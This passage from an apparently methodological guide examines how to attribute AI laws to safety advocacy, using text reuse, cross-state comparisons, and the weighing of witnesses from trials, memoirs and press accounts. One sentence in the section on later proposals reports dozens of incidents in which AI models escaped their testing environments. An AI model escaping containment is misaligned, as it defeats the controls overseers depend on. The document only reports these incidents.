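When two texts share distinctive wording in the same order and the dates fit, text reuse can establish where the words came from. This shows that the source contributed to the law's content, but not that the law passed because of it. A sponsor who has already decided to introduce a bill may simply take the most convenient draft. Also, many of the matches in Pham and colleagues' study are in bills that were only introduced, and most bills never become law.

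Text reuse also does not show that the law would have lacked an equivalent provision without that source. In the invented example of a duty to report incidents, the final law might copy the group's clause exactly. But if several other organisations had proposed something similar, the chance of the law including such a duty without this group might have been 0.8. The group would then have raised that chance by only 0.2, even though it wrote the whole clause. It could claim more credit for the details. If every rival draft gave companies 72 hours to report and the group's draft gave them 15 days, the group probably caused the longer deadline, whether or not that improved the law.

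### Why private influence looks smaller than it was

A program can compare only the documents that researchers have. Workday marked its draft confidential, and the public learned of the resemblance because Recorded Future News obtained a copy. OpenAI's paper became public only after a records request. Other drafts were presumably never released, and a search for reused text would miss any influence they had.

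Rewriting can also hide the influence of advocates who work inside the process. Legislative lawyers put proposals into their own style, and officials may prefer not to be seen copying. If CeSIA had explained the gap in the UNESCO report over the phone and left the group's editor to write the missing section, its effect on the content might have been the same, but comparing the texts would not have revealed it. Requests to delete text are even harder to detect this way. OpenAI's request to drop an amendment could have succeeded completely without leaving any shared wording, because the amendment would not appear in the final text.

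Counting matches in wording favours groups that publish model bills, because their drafts are easy to find and compare with the final text. It also misses some outside pressure, since a campaign for "binding regulation" supplies no clauses to copy. Researchers can correct some of this by adding private documents as they emerge and by comparing successive drafts of a law as well as the final one. Comments on proposed rules are a good place to start, because both the requests and the drafts are public.

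### Checklist for a match

1. Find the earliest dated version of both documents, and check whether the advocate's text really came first.
2. Search for the shared wording in older laws, bills in other states, international texts and industry papers.
3. Remove standard legal phrases and borrowed definitions before counting anything.
4. State the method and threshold, and repeat the comparison with a stricter and a looser one.
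5. Run the same comparison on texts that cannot have copied the document, to see how many matches arise without copying.
6. Read every match that matters. Note what changed, especially deadlines, exemptions and the word "not".
7. Look for a route: a meeting, an email, a sponsor's statement, or a legislator who passed the text on.
8. Count repeated filings of the same bill once, and separate bills that became law from those that did not.
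9. If only the requests match, list everyone else who made them and estimate how likely the outcome was anyway.
10. If nothing matches, consider how likely it is that the advocate's documents would be available, and whether the advice was to take something out.

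## Comparing places that did and did not act

Shared wording can show where a clause came from, but not whether the law would have existed without the people who wrote the clause. Nobody can observe what California would have done in 2025 without AI safety campaigners, but its actions that year can be compared with what other states did and with what California did the year before. If another place, or the same place at another time, is similar enough, its decision can be used to estimate what would have happened.

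### Three ways to borrow a counterfactual

In the simplest method, most-similar comparison, a researcher looks for two cases that are alike in every relevant way except that only one had the suspected cause, and checks whether the outcomes differ. But real cases differ in several ways at once. Four possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and a pair of cases covers only two of them.

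Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in places where campaigners worked with the change in places where they didn't. Suppose campaigners work in 20 states and not in 20 others. The share of states where a frontier AI bill gets out of committee rises from 10% to 40% in the campaign states and from 10% to 25% in the others. The 15-point rise in the other states is an estimate of what would have happened in the campaign states anyway, so the campaign's estimated effect is the other 15 points of the 30-point rise.

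The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the campaign. This is usually not the case, because campaigners choose states where a legislator already wants a bill, and the estimated effect then includes that legislator's work. The campaign must also not have affected the states it did not target. If two of the five bills there were copied from campaign states, the rise without any campaign would have been 5 points, and the campaign's true effect in its own states was 25 points, not 15.

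Synthetic control suits cases where a single place acted. The researcher builds a weighted average of several other places, choosing the weights so that its record before the change matches that of the place that acted, and uses its later record to estimate what would have happened without the change. This needs a long run of measurements from before the change and a pool of similar places that did not act. To see whether the gap between the actual and estimated records could be due to chance, the researcher repeats the exercise for each place in the pool as if it had acted. With 19 places in the pool, the strongest possible result is that the real gap is the largest of 20.

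Frontier AI laws meet few of these conditions. SB 53 was the first in the United States, so every state had zero such laws before September 2025. All the states therefore have the same trend, and any mixture of other states matches California's history perfectly. The checks that normally expose a bad comparison would pass for any comparison, and the method would credit SB 53 to anything that set California apart, including its many AI company offices. There are also very few such laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, listed three states with frontier laws in October 2026: California, New York and Illinois.

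Counting adoption as yes or no also hides reversals. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. Its governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### When places copy one another

These methods all assume that what happens in one place does not affect the others. Researchers who compare societies call the failure of this assumption Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected that societies with the same custom might have borrowed it.

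This problem is serious in AI policy. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compared six American state bills with the EU's rules and two sets of industry commitments. It attributed their similarity partly to the same people working on all of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report of the California governor's expert group. State legislators coordinated their bills, many of the same civil society groups took part in both Europe and America, and largely the same companies gave their views.

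Because states copy each other's laws, three similar laws are not three independent tests, and an effort in one state can contribute to a law in another. Suppose New York has a 0.6 chance of adopting a frontier law if California has one and a 0.2 chance if it does not, a difference of 0.4. A campaign that raises California's chance by 0.3 then raises New York's by 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, even if it does no work in New York.

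### California's two attempts

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. Scott Wiener sponsored both bills, so a change of governor or sponsor cannot explain the different outcomes. Four other things differed. The details come from CSIS, KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, and KQED's interview three weeks earlier with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (KQED 2025).

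| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, including the ability to shut a model down | Large developers publish safety frameworks; developers report serious incidents |
| Governor's expert group | None until the veto | Reported in June 2025 |
| Company positions | Heavy lobbying against it; Anthropic had "mixed feelings" | Anthropic endorsed it and Meta called it a positive step; trade groups still opposed it |
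| Advocacy | Three co-sponsoring groups, including Encode | Encode and a coalition of more than 20 groups |

Advocacy is the weakest candidate for explaining the difference because it was present both times, but it may still have been necessary. Epidemiologists use the example of a lamp that needs both a bulb and power. If the bulb was in place on both nights, only the power can explain why the lamp lit on one of them, even though the lamp needed the bulb too. Finding out whether SB 53 needed its campaigners would require a California with the same moderate bill and no campaign, which doesn't exist.

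Company positions changed largely because the content of the legislation had. Amodei told KQED that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and gone out of date, whereas Anthropic already did what SB 53 required. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have helped persuade Newsom, but it was mostly a result of the lighter bill, so it should not count as a separate explanation.

The expert group influenced the content of SB 53. Wiener said he wrote the bill to align with the group's findings, and the law contains the transparency rules and whistleblower protections that the group recommended. The group also favoured independent audits. CSIS found that a requirement to hire an outside evaluator entered the bill in July 2025, a month after the group's report, but was gone from the final text. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that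 the law had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The group's recommendations seem to have stayed in the law only where companies could accept them.

That leaves content as the difference most able to explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, though not for the reason he gave. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 is open to the same objection, because its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators also dropped a clause from SB 53 telling the attorney general to propose a remedy if smaller developers became a catastrophic risk. If that objection had decided the matter, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53's lighter burden on companies fits both decisions better.

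Two things weaken even this conclusion. Between the two bills, a new federal administration took office and opposed state rules on AI, which may have made signing more attractive to a Democratic governor. The bills were also stages of one process. Newsom announced the expert group in his message vetoing SB 1047, so without the failed bill there might have been no group and no SB 53 in 2025. A comparison that counts 2024 as a failure would miss what may have been the campaign's largest contribution.

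### New York's rewritten bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes a second one with agreed changes, known as chapter amendments (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). In December, Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole act. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the replacement was SB 53's text with minimal changes. She signed a compromise on 19 December.

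| Provision | Legislature's bill | Governor's draft | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on developers with | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Smaller models trained to mimic large ones | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
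| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

One explanation for the rewrite is industry money. Leading the Future is a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the week of the governor's draft, it launched an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the advertisement had scared Hochul. Dayen, executive editor of the progressive magazine The American Prospect, reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the local technology lobby, had recently held fundraisers for her. But Bores had also held one for her, which raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said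 donations had no effect on her decisions.

The other explanation is harmonisation. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, point out that matching laws spare developers much of the extra burden that critics of state regulation had predicted. President Trump was promising an executive order against state AI laws that same week, and some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. A governor who wanted a lasting law had reason to copy one that companies already had to obey. However, Phillips-Robins and Singer note that Hochul never publicly explained the change, and they think it probably reflected a view that SB 53's approach was less exposed to an industry backlash, which would make harmonisation partly a way of avoiding that backlash.

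One report seems to separate the two explanations. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that the governor's draft ignored those preferences and so went further than the group had asked. A governor simply following Tech:NYC's instructions would not have done that. But Dayen cites a Tech:NYC representative who told the New York Times that the group wanted the act to be closer to California's law. The two reports are compatible if Tech:NYC wanted California's approach with a few exceptions.

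The report is only weak evidence against a broader version of the money explanation. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging that the act mirror SB 53 more closely, and these companies had more to spend than a city trade group. If the chance of a near-verbatim copy was 0.8 if Hochul wanted uniform rules and 0.5 if she mainly wanted to placate the industry, and the two motives were equally likely beforehand, the copy raises the probability that she wanted uniform rules only to 0.62. Lapowsky's sources were also critics of the draft and had a reason to make it look extreme.

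Neither explanation fully fits the agreed text, because a governor set on uniform rules or on pleasing companies would have resisted the 72-hour deadline. Gluck lists further departures from California's law in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. New York's law requires large developers to register, lets a regulator write further rules, and has no whistleblower protections of its own. Hochul apparently wanted a deal enough to concede these points.

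The governor's draft is unusually useful for judging the sponsors' influence because it records roughly what she would have signed without their resistance. The difference between the draft and the agreed text shows what their bargaining added. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the shorter deadline, a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, a requirement for more detailed safety plans, and a new oversight office. This comparison probably overstates the sponsors' influence a little, since people rarely open a negotiation with the most they would accept.

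Comparing only these three texts would also miss provisions that were removed earlier. According to MultiState, the bill that Bores introduced required independent audits and protected whistleblowers, but amendments removed both provisions before the legislature passed it.

SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made substitute for the legislature's text, which probably made New York's final law weaker. Without that substitute, she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The Californian campaigners may therefore have made New York more likely to have a law, but also made that law less strict.

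### Illinois, Utah and the proposals since

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Unlike the laws in California and New York, it requires outside evaluation, so the loss of audit requirements in those two states was not inevitable. It is not stricter in every respect. CSIS reports that it usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does.

Several things could explain why the audit duty survived. Illinois acted third, when companies were already preparing to comply with two similar laws. It also acted after Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026. According to CSIS, that release made even the Trump administration more concerned about frontier AI. Advocates may have been better organised, too. Illinois differs from California and New York in all these ways, so comparing the three states cannot show which explanation is right.

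Utah is the more useful contrast because it did not act. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, used the same computing and revenue thresholds and 15-day deadline as SB 53, and also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Fiefia had withdrawn it.

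A bill close to California's failed in Utah, while a stricter one passed in Illinois. Democrats run all three states that have frontier laws, and a letter from a Republican White House probably carries more weight with Republican legislators. Party control may matter more than the differences between these bills, but five decided cases are too few to establish that.

California has since provided a third observation of the same governor. In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for the state to set safety standards, require independent testing, and order the shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped their testing environments. He had also recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations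 that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. One of the most disputed parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 was a requirement to be able to shut models down. His tolerance for strict rules was therefore not fixed, and any explanation of the 2024 veto based on his character or his donors also has to account for this change.

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would originally have barred new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan now proposed to let stricter state laws stand. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, she was considering going ahead without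 Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If some version passes, later state laws will be even less independent of one another, because every legislature will start from the same federal minimum.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

AI safety efforts have had some of the strongest inside access anywhere in the United Kingdom's government. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests frontier models and advises ministers. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) put the institute's budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart. ControlAI has briefed more than 150 lawmakers. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The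 government did not consider a ban the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Even so, Britain had no frontier AI law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In November a House of Commons committee was still asking for a bill. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee found that the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee wanted a separate regulator with legal powers to pause risky training and block releases.

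The European Union regulates frontier models through the AI Act, adopted in 2024, even though CSIS reports that negotiators for the member states were reluctant from the start to impose obligations on frontier developers. The EU was already well into negotiating a general AI law when ChatGPT came out, so supporters of frontier rules needed only to add a chapter to it. Supporters in Britain would have had to persuade a government to start a new bill. Had Britain still been an EU member, the Act would have applied there too, whatever British campaigners did.

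The contrast supports the conclusion that trusted access to officials and widespread support in Parliament are not enough to produce a law. British inside work may still have had other effects. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs that AI was near a tipping point, citing the institute's view that capabilities might outrun people's ability to control them. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out his plans to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and to create a cabinet committee on AI. Officials inside government seem to have influenced what the prime minister worried about and said, but a researcher who counted only laws would record their work as a failure.

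The contrast also does not show that outside pressure works better than inside work. Companies, academics and campaigners worked on the EU's rules through both private and public channels, and we cannot observe what AI Act the EU would have negotiated without them.

### Adoption, strictness and timing

CSIS's six state bills plus Utah's make seven. By October 2026 three had become law, two had failed, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were not yet law. Three of seven is well above the 5–30% starting range for passing a measure, but the count includes only bills that got far enough to be noticed. The seven cases are reasonable evidence that lighter bills pass more easily where the governing party is sympathetic. They are very weak evidence about whether a law needed a campaign, since no state is known to have passed one without any safety advocates at work.

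For that question, California's history is more informative than the comparison. Researchers and activists helped to start and draft SB 1047, and its veto led to the expert group. Without safety efforts, California would have had perhaps a one in five chance of having a frontier AI law by the end of 2025. That is a rough estimate, and someone who thinks ChatGPT alone would have led the legislature in the companies' home state to act could reasonably double it.

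The evidence on strictness is better because researchers can compare successive drafts. California and New York both dropped audit requirements from their bills, and companies opposed the stricter proposals in both states. New York very probably got its 72-hour deadline because the sponsors refused to accept the governor's draft. It is still unknown who deserves credit for the audit requirement in Illinois, and the amendments and committee testimony there are the obvious place to look.

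Timing is the hardest question to settle. New York's legislature passed its bill before California's SB 53 became law, so that law cannot have caused the vote, although the earlier fight over SB 1047 might have encouraged it. ChatGPT, the 2023 open letters and new research on AI risks also reached every state at about the same time. Comparing states cancels out anything that affected them all equally, so if AI safety work mainly made catastrophic risk a normal subject for legislators everywhere, even a perfect difference-in-differences study would put the effect of that work at zero.

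The next legislative sessions will provide better tests if people write down their predictions first. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate in November, plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027. If it passes with similar text and the White House stays silent, that would be strong evidence that the letter stopped it in 2026. Michigan's bill still requires audits. If that requirement survives as well, it will be harder to treat Illinois as an exception.

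## Weighing interviews, memoirs, leaks and court records

Comparing states could not show why Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act or what led to Governor Newsom's veto. Bills and votes record what officials did, but a researcher usually depends on people who were there to learn the officials' reasons. Those people forget things, repeat what others told them and often stand to gain from a particular answer.

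### Grading a witness

How much weight an account deserves depends mostly on whether the witness was present, when they gave the account, whether they were under oath, what they stood to gain, and whether an independent record matches it.

A witness should have been in a position to observe what they describe. An aide who sat in every meeting can testify to what a president said, but can only infer what persuaded him. The date of an account matters because people remember events differently once they know the outcome. An adviser whose memo preceded a law will tend to recall the memo as more important than it seemed at the time. An oath gives a witness a reason to be careful, and cross-examination exposes gaps that a friendly interviewer would leave alone. A source's stake in the story doesn't make the account false, but it shows where to expect exaggeration. A statement that embarrasses the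 speaker deserves extra weight.

The usual order of reliability, from best to worst, is this:

| Source | Main strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, messages or minutes from the time | The writer did not know how things would turn out | Writers try to please their readers, and lawyers or leakers choose what comes out |
| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and the other side asks questions | Witnesses forget, or answer only what the lawyers ask |
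| On-record interview | Others can contradict a named speaker | The speaker protects an employer or a reputation |
| Anonymous briefing | People can reveal what might cost them their jobs | Readers cannot tell whether the source was present, or whether two sources are one person |
| Memoir | Gives private conversations and motives | Hindsight, with the author at the centre of events |

The order is only a default. A memoir based on a diary can be better evidence than an interview given years after the event, and an anonymous eyewitness can be a better source than a named person who wasn't there.

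The lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI shows why documents written at the time of events should carry more weight than later sworn testimony. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. According to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, OpenAI's lawyer produced documents that contradicted Musk's testimony.

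Some of the exhibits record private reasoning that would not have appeared in a press release. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an exchange from January 2016, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had complained that OpenAI's founders were promoting open-source AI, which he thought dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Musk and Sam Altman that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

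That is better evidence of what they thought in 2016 than anything they could say now. It is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI published so little about GPT-4 seven years later, when the company also had commercial reasons for secrecy. It also doesn't show that Hassabis changed Sutskever's mind, since Sutskever may already have agreed with him.

Emails also record plans that may never be carried out. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the new lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman had suggested a month earlier that Musk commit $100 million, so he had a reason to reassure Musk. Only the bylaws could show whether the rule existed.

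Courts also collect evidence for their own purposes. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge told lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". If the exhibits don't mention a particular safety policy, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody discussed it. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but its verdict on Musk's legal claims does not settle which witness was right about a safety decision.

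### Why an OpenAI model went to the safety board

Trial testimony does give the reason for one such decision. OpenAI had a deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department did not think a new model needed to go through the board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts did not match. To be safe, she made sure the model went to the board.

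Murati made the decision herself and explained it under oath, so her testimony is strong evidence of her reason. But she testified long after the event, she went on to found a rival company, and the story reflects well on her. On the other hand, she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", which someone seeking credit as a safety campaigner would not say. If she is right, the review happened because one executive double-checked another's statement. Outside pressure may have contributed to the board's existence, but it plays no part in her account of this decision.

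Other accounts seem to confirm hers, but at least one is secondhand. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, who were considering whether to dismiss Altman, and included a section on this episode. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that every screenshot in the section came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the board, and said he had "secondhand knowledge".

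This is circular reporting, in which several accounts that look independent come from one person. Here the shared source was also hidden. The journalist Keach Hagey reports, in a book passage quoted by Reece (2025), that the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence. Anyone who heard about the episode from both a director and Sutskever would have counted two witnesses when there was one. The screenshots are stronger evidence than the memo around them because they preserve messages from the time. Kwon's own account would be an even better check.

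In the same deposition, a lawyer read Sutskever two sentences about his thoughts from Hagey's Wall Street Journal article, for which he had not spoken to her. He confirmed that he had been waiting until the board's make-up would allow Altman's removal, but corrected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Reporters who describe the thoughts of someone they did not interview usually rely on other people's impressions, so those passages of a book need the most checking.

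Passages about events that documents may have recorded are easier to check. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of Hagey's book, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one. The committee's minutes, if it kept any, could settle how many it approved.

Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI, thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, and had founded a different AI company. A researcher should note these interests beside his testimony.

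### A film and an executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and told agencies to set testing standards and write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. That morning, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien 2023, Associated Press) described what had led to the order. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the reporters that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

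Reed's remark does not rule out that Biden was already worried before the film, and it does not mention the order. Other outlets made larger claims, though all of them relied on what Reed had told the Associated Press. Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's villain had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. ComicBook.com also reported that the film inspired the order, in *Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI*. The A.V. Club went further in its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*.

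GameSpot's *Mission Impossible* and The A.V. Club both called Reed the chief of staff, although Jeff Zients held that job. Shared mistakes are often a better sign of copying than shared facts, because two writers can get the same fact right independently. Here the sign is weak, since anyone might drop the word "deputy" from Reed's title.

Reed was present and spoke within months of seeing the film, but he was not under oath and had reason to portray the president as engaged. He was also responsible for the policy. Three months after the executive order, he convened the council of officials overseeing its progress, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

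Boak and O'Brien's article contains several other explanations. The last column is an inference about which part of the order each would help to explain:

| Influence | Source of the account | What it might explain |
|---|---|---|
| The film | Reed | No particular provision |
| Fake images of Biden and his dog, and voice cloning | Reed | Labelling and watermarking |
| Biden's instruction to move faster than normal government | Zients | Timing |
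| Two meetings each of his science advisers and his Cabinet | The reporters, without a named source | General direction |
| Meetings with technology executives, and the July commitments | The reporters | Sharing of safety tests |
| Pressure from labour and civil rights groups | The reporters, and an ACLU official | Worker and civil rights sections |

The six accounts are not all independent. Reed and Zients worked in the same office and had the same reasons to speak to the press that week. The ACLU official worked elsewhere and had different reasons, but her organisation benefits from being seen as influential. The account of the fake images fits a specific provision, though companies had already promised in July to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Nobody in the article explains who proposed compulsory sharing of safety tests, the provision closest to the concerns of AI safety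 groups.

The dates make the film an unlikely cause. Biden met company heads in May and outside experts in June, before the film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. When the White House announced the companies' commitments on 21 July, it said it was already developing an executive order.

The anecdote adds little evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there was a 0.05 chance that the order would have been noticeably different without the film. The chance that Reed would tell the story might be 0.5 if the film mattered and 0.3 if it did not, because a president watching Tom Cruise fight an AI is a good story for reporters either way. Hearing the story then raises the probability that the film mattered from 0.05 to 0.08. Treating the Associated Press report and the four retellings as five independent witnesses would wrongly raise it to 0.40.

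If Reed was truthful, the anecdote establishes that Biden saw the film. It also shows that the aide in charge of AI policy was happy for the public to know that a rogue AI had worried the president. It cannot show that the order depended on the film. Readers remember the anecdote better than a second Cabinet meeting, but that doesn't show which mattered more.

### Testimony from the side that lost

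After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the blog Astral Codex Ten published a retrospective based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. Its author disclosed this at the start and gave his only personal connection, a former girlfriend who had been asked to explain AI risk to a state senator. She later heard that the senator had taken her words to heart, so readers get that claim second-hand.

Senator Wiener gave his own account a year later on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He recalled that people he trusted, including start-up founders and staff at AI labs, had asked him to talk about AI safety. He said dinners and salons followed, and the first version of SB 1047 came out of those conversations. The blog also mentions salons, but it took that detail from the New York Times, whose source may have been Wiener himself, so it adds little support to his account.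 The former girlfriend's conversation could have been one of many. A diary entry would show when it took place, but probably not how much it mattered.

The retrospective blames the defeat on Newsom's donors, particularly the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall vote. People who lose have a reason to favour this explanation, because it means their bill and tactics were not at fault. The retrospective does not show that any of its sources saw Newsom make the decision. Even so, its doubts about his stated reason for the veto have held up fairly well, since he later signed a law open to the same objection. Its scorn for his new expert group has not held up well, because the group's report shaped SB 53.

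Figures in interviews also need checking. Wiener remembered polls showing support "pushing 80%", including one that supporters and opponents designed together. The blog gives that poll's result as 62% to 25%. He may have been thinking of another poll, but a researcher should quote the published figure.

Wiener also answered the charge that supporters had written the bill in secret. He said he had published an outline in 2023, texted the link to investors and technology executives, and received almost no reply. He said he later sent a draft to several people who went on to oppose the bill, but he would not name them. The outline is public and dated. The best witnesses for his other claims are the opponents who received the texts, because confirming his account would weaken their own complaint.

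### What 17 interviews can show

Researchers can also interview many people to find out how influence usually works. Wei, Ezell and colleagues did this for AI companies in the United States in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), because most information about industry influence is not public. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with American civil society organisations and four with European think tanks. They found people through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and promised them anonymity.

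Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then showed a table of ways in which companies might influence policy. Interviewees could add to the table, and said which methods mattered most. Two of the team then classified the transcripts independently. These were the channels that came up most:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
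|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost America its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and social dinners |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to executives who build the technology |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Shaping press coverage that officials read |

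The figures count interviews in which experts thought a channel was important, and do not measure how much any channel changed policy. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, meaning turned it to private ends at the public's expense. Interviewees were also shown a table first, which may have prompted answers they would not otherwise have given.

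The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. This probably helped others speak freely, but it left out the people who knew which requests the companies had made and which had failed. Shared sources are also a problem. Two experts separately raised the case of Cédric O, a former French official who lobbied on the EU's AI Act for the start-up Mistral. The press had covered it in 2023, so both may have learned of it from the same articles.

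The study is most useful for suggesting where to look. Someone investigating one law could use the agenda-setting finding to ask which officials first heard a particular argument, from whom and in which month. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, used news articles instead of interviews. They identified 27 patterns of corporate influence in coverage of large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can supply the names and dates that anonymous interviews lack, but they contain only what reporters noticed, and heavy coverage of one episode can make that kind of episode look common.

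### An interview procedure

1. Before the interview, write down the rival explanations and what each predicts this person would have seen.
2. Begin with dates and documents. Ask when the person first heard of the measure, who was in the meeting and whether they can check a calendar or an old email.
3. For each claim, ask "How do you know?" and record whether they saw it, heard it or read it. If they heard it, ask from whom.
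4. Ask when they thought the decision was settled, and what made them think so.
5. Only then ask what caused the change, without offering a list. Show any list of possible causes afterwards and record the new answers separately.
6. Ask what the person wanted at the time, who employed them and what they do now.
7. Ask about failures, such as requests that officials refused or arguments that annoyed them.
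8. Put the same questions to an opponent and to the official who held the pen. Ask the opponent which argument they found hardest to answer, and the official what the draft contained before the advocate arrived.
9. Ask what would have happened otherwise, in terms specific enough to check: "If that memo had not come, what would you have sent the minister on Friday?" Then look for the earlier draft.
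10. Draw a line from each account to its source. Count accounts that meet at one person as one, and go back to anyone whose story a document contradicts.

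## Discounting claims and denials of credit

Most statements about who caused a law reach the public through press releases, annual reports and replies to journalists, without an interviewer asking how the writer knows. The writers have an audience in mind, and a researcher who knows that audience can usually predict whether they will claim credit or deny it.

### Who gains from claiming credit and who from denying it

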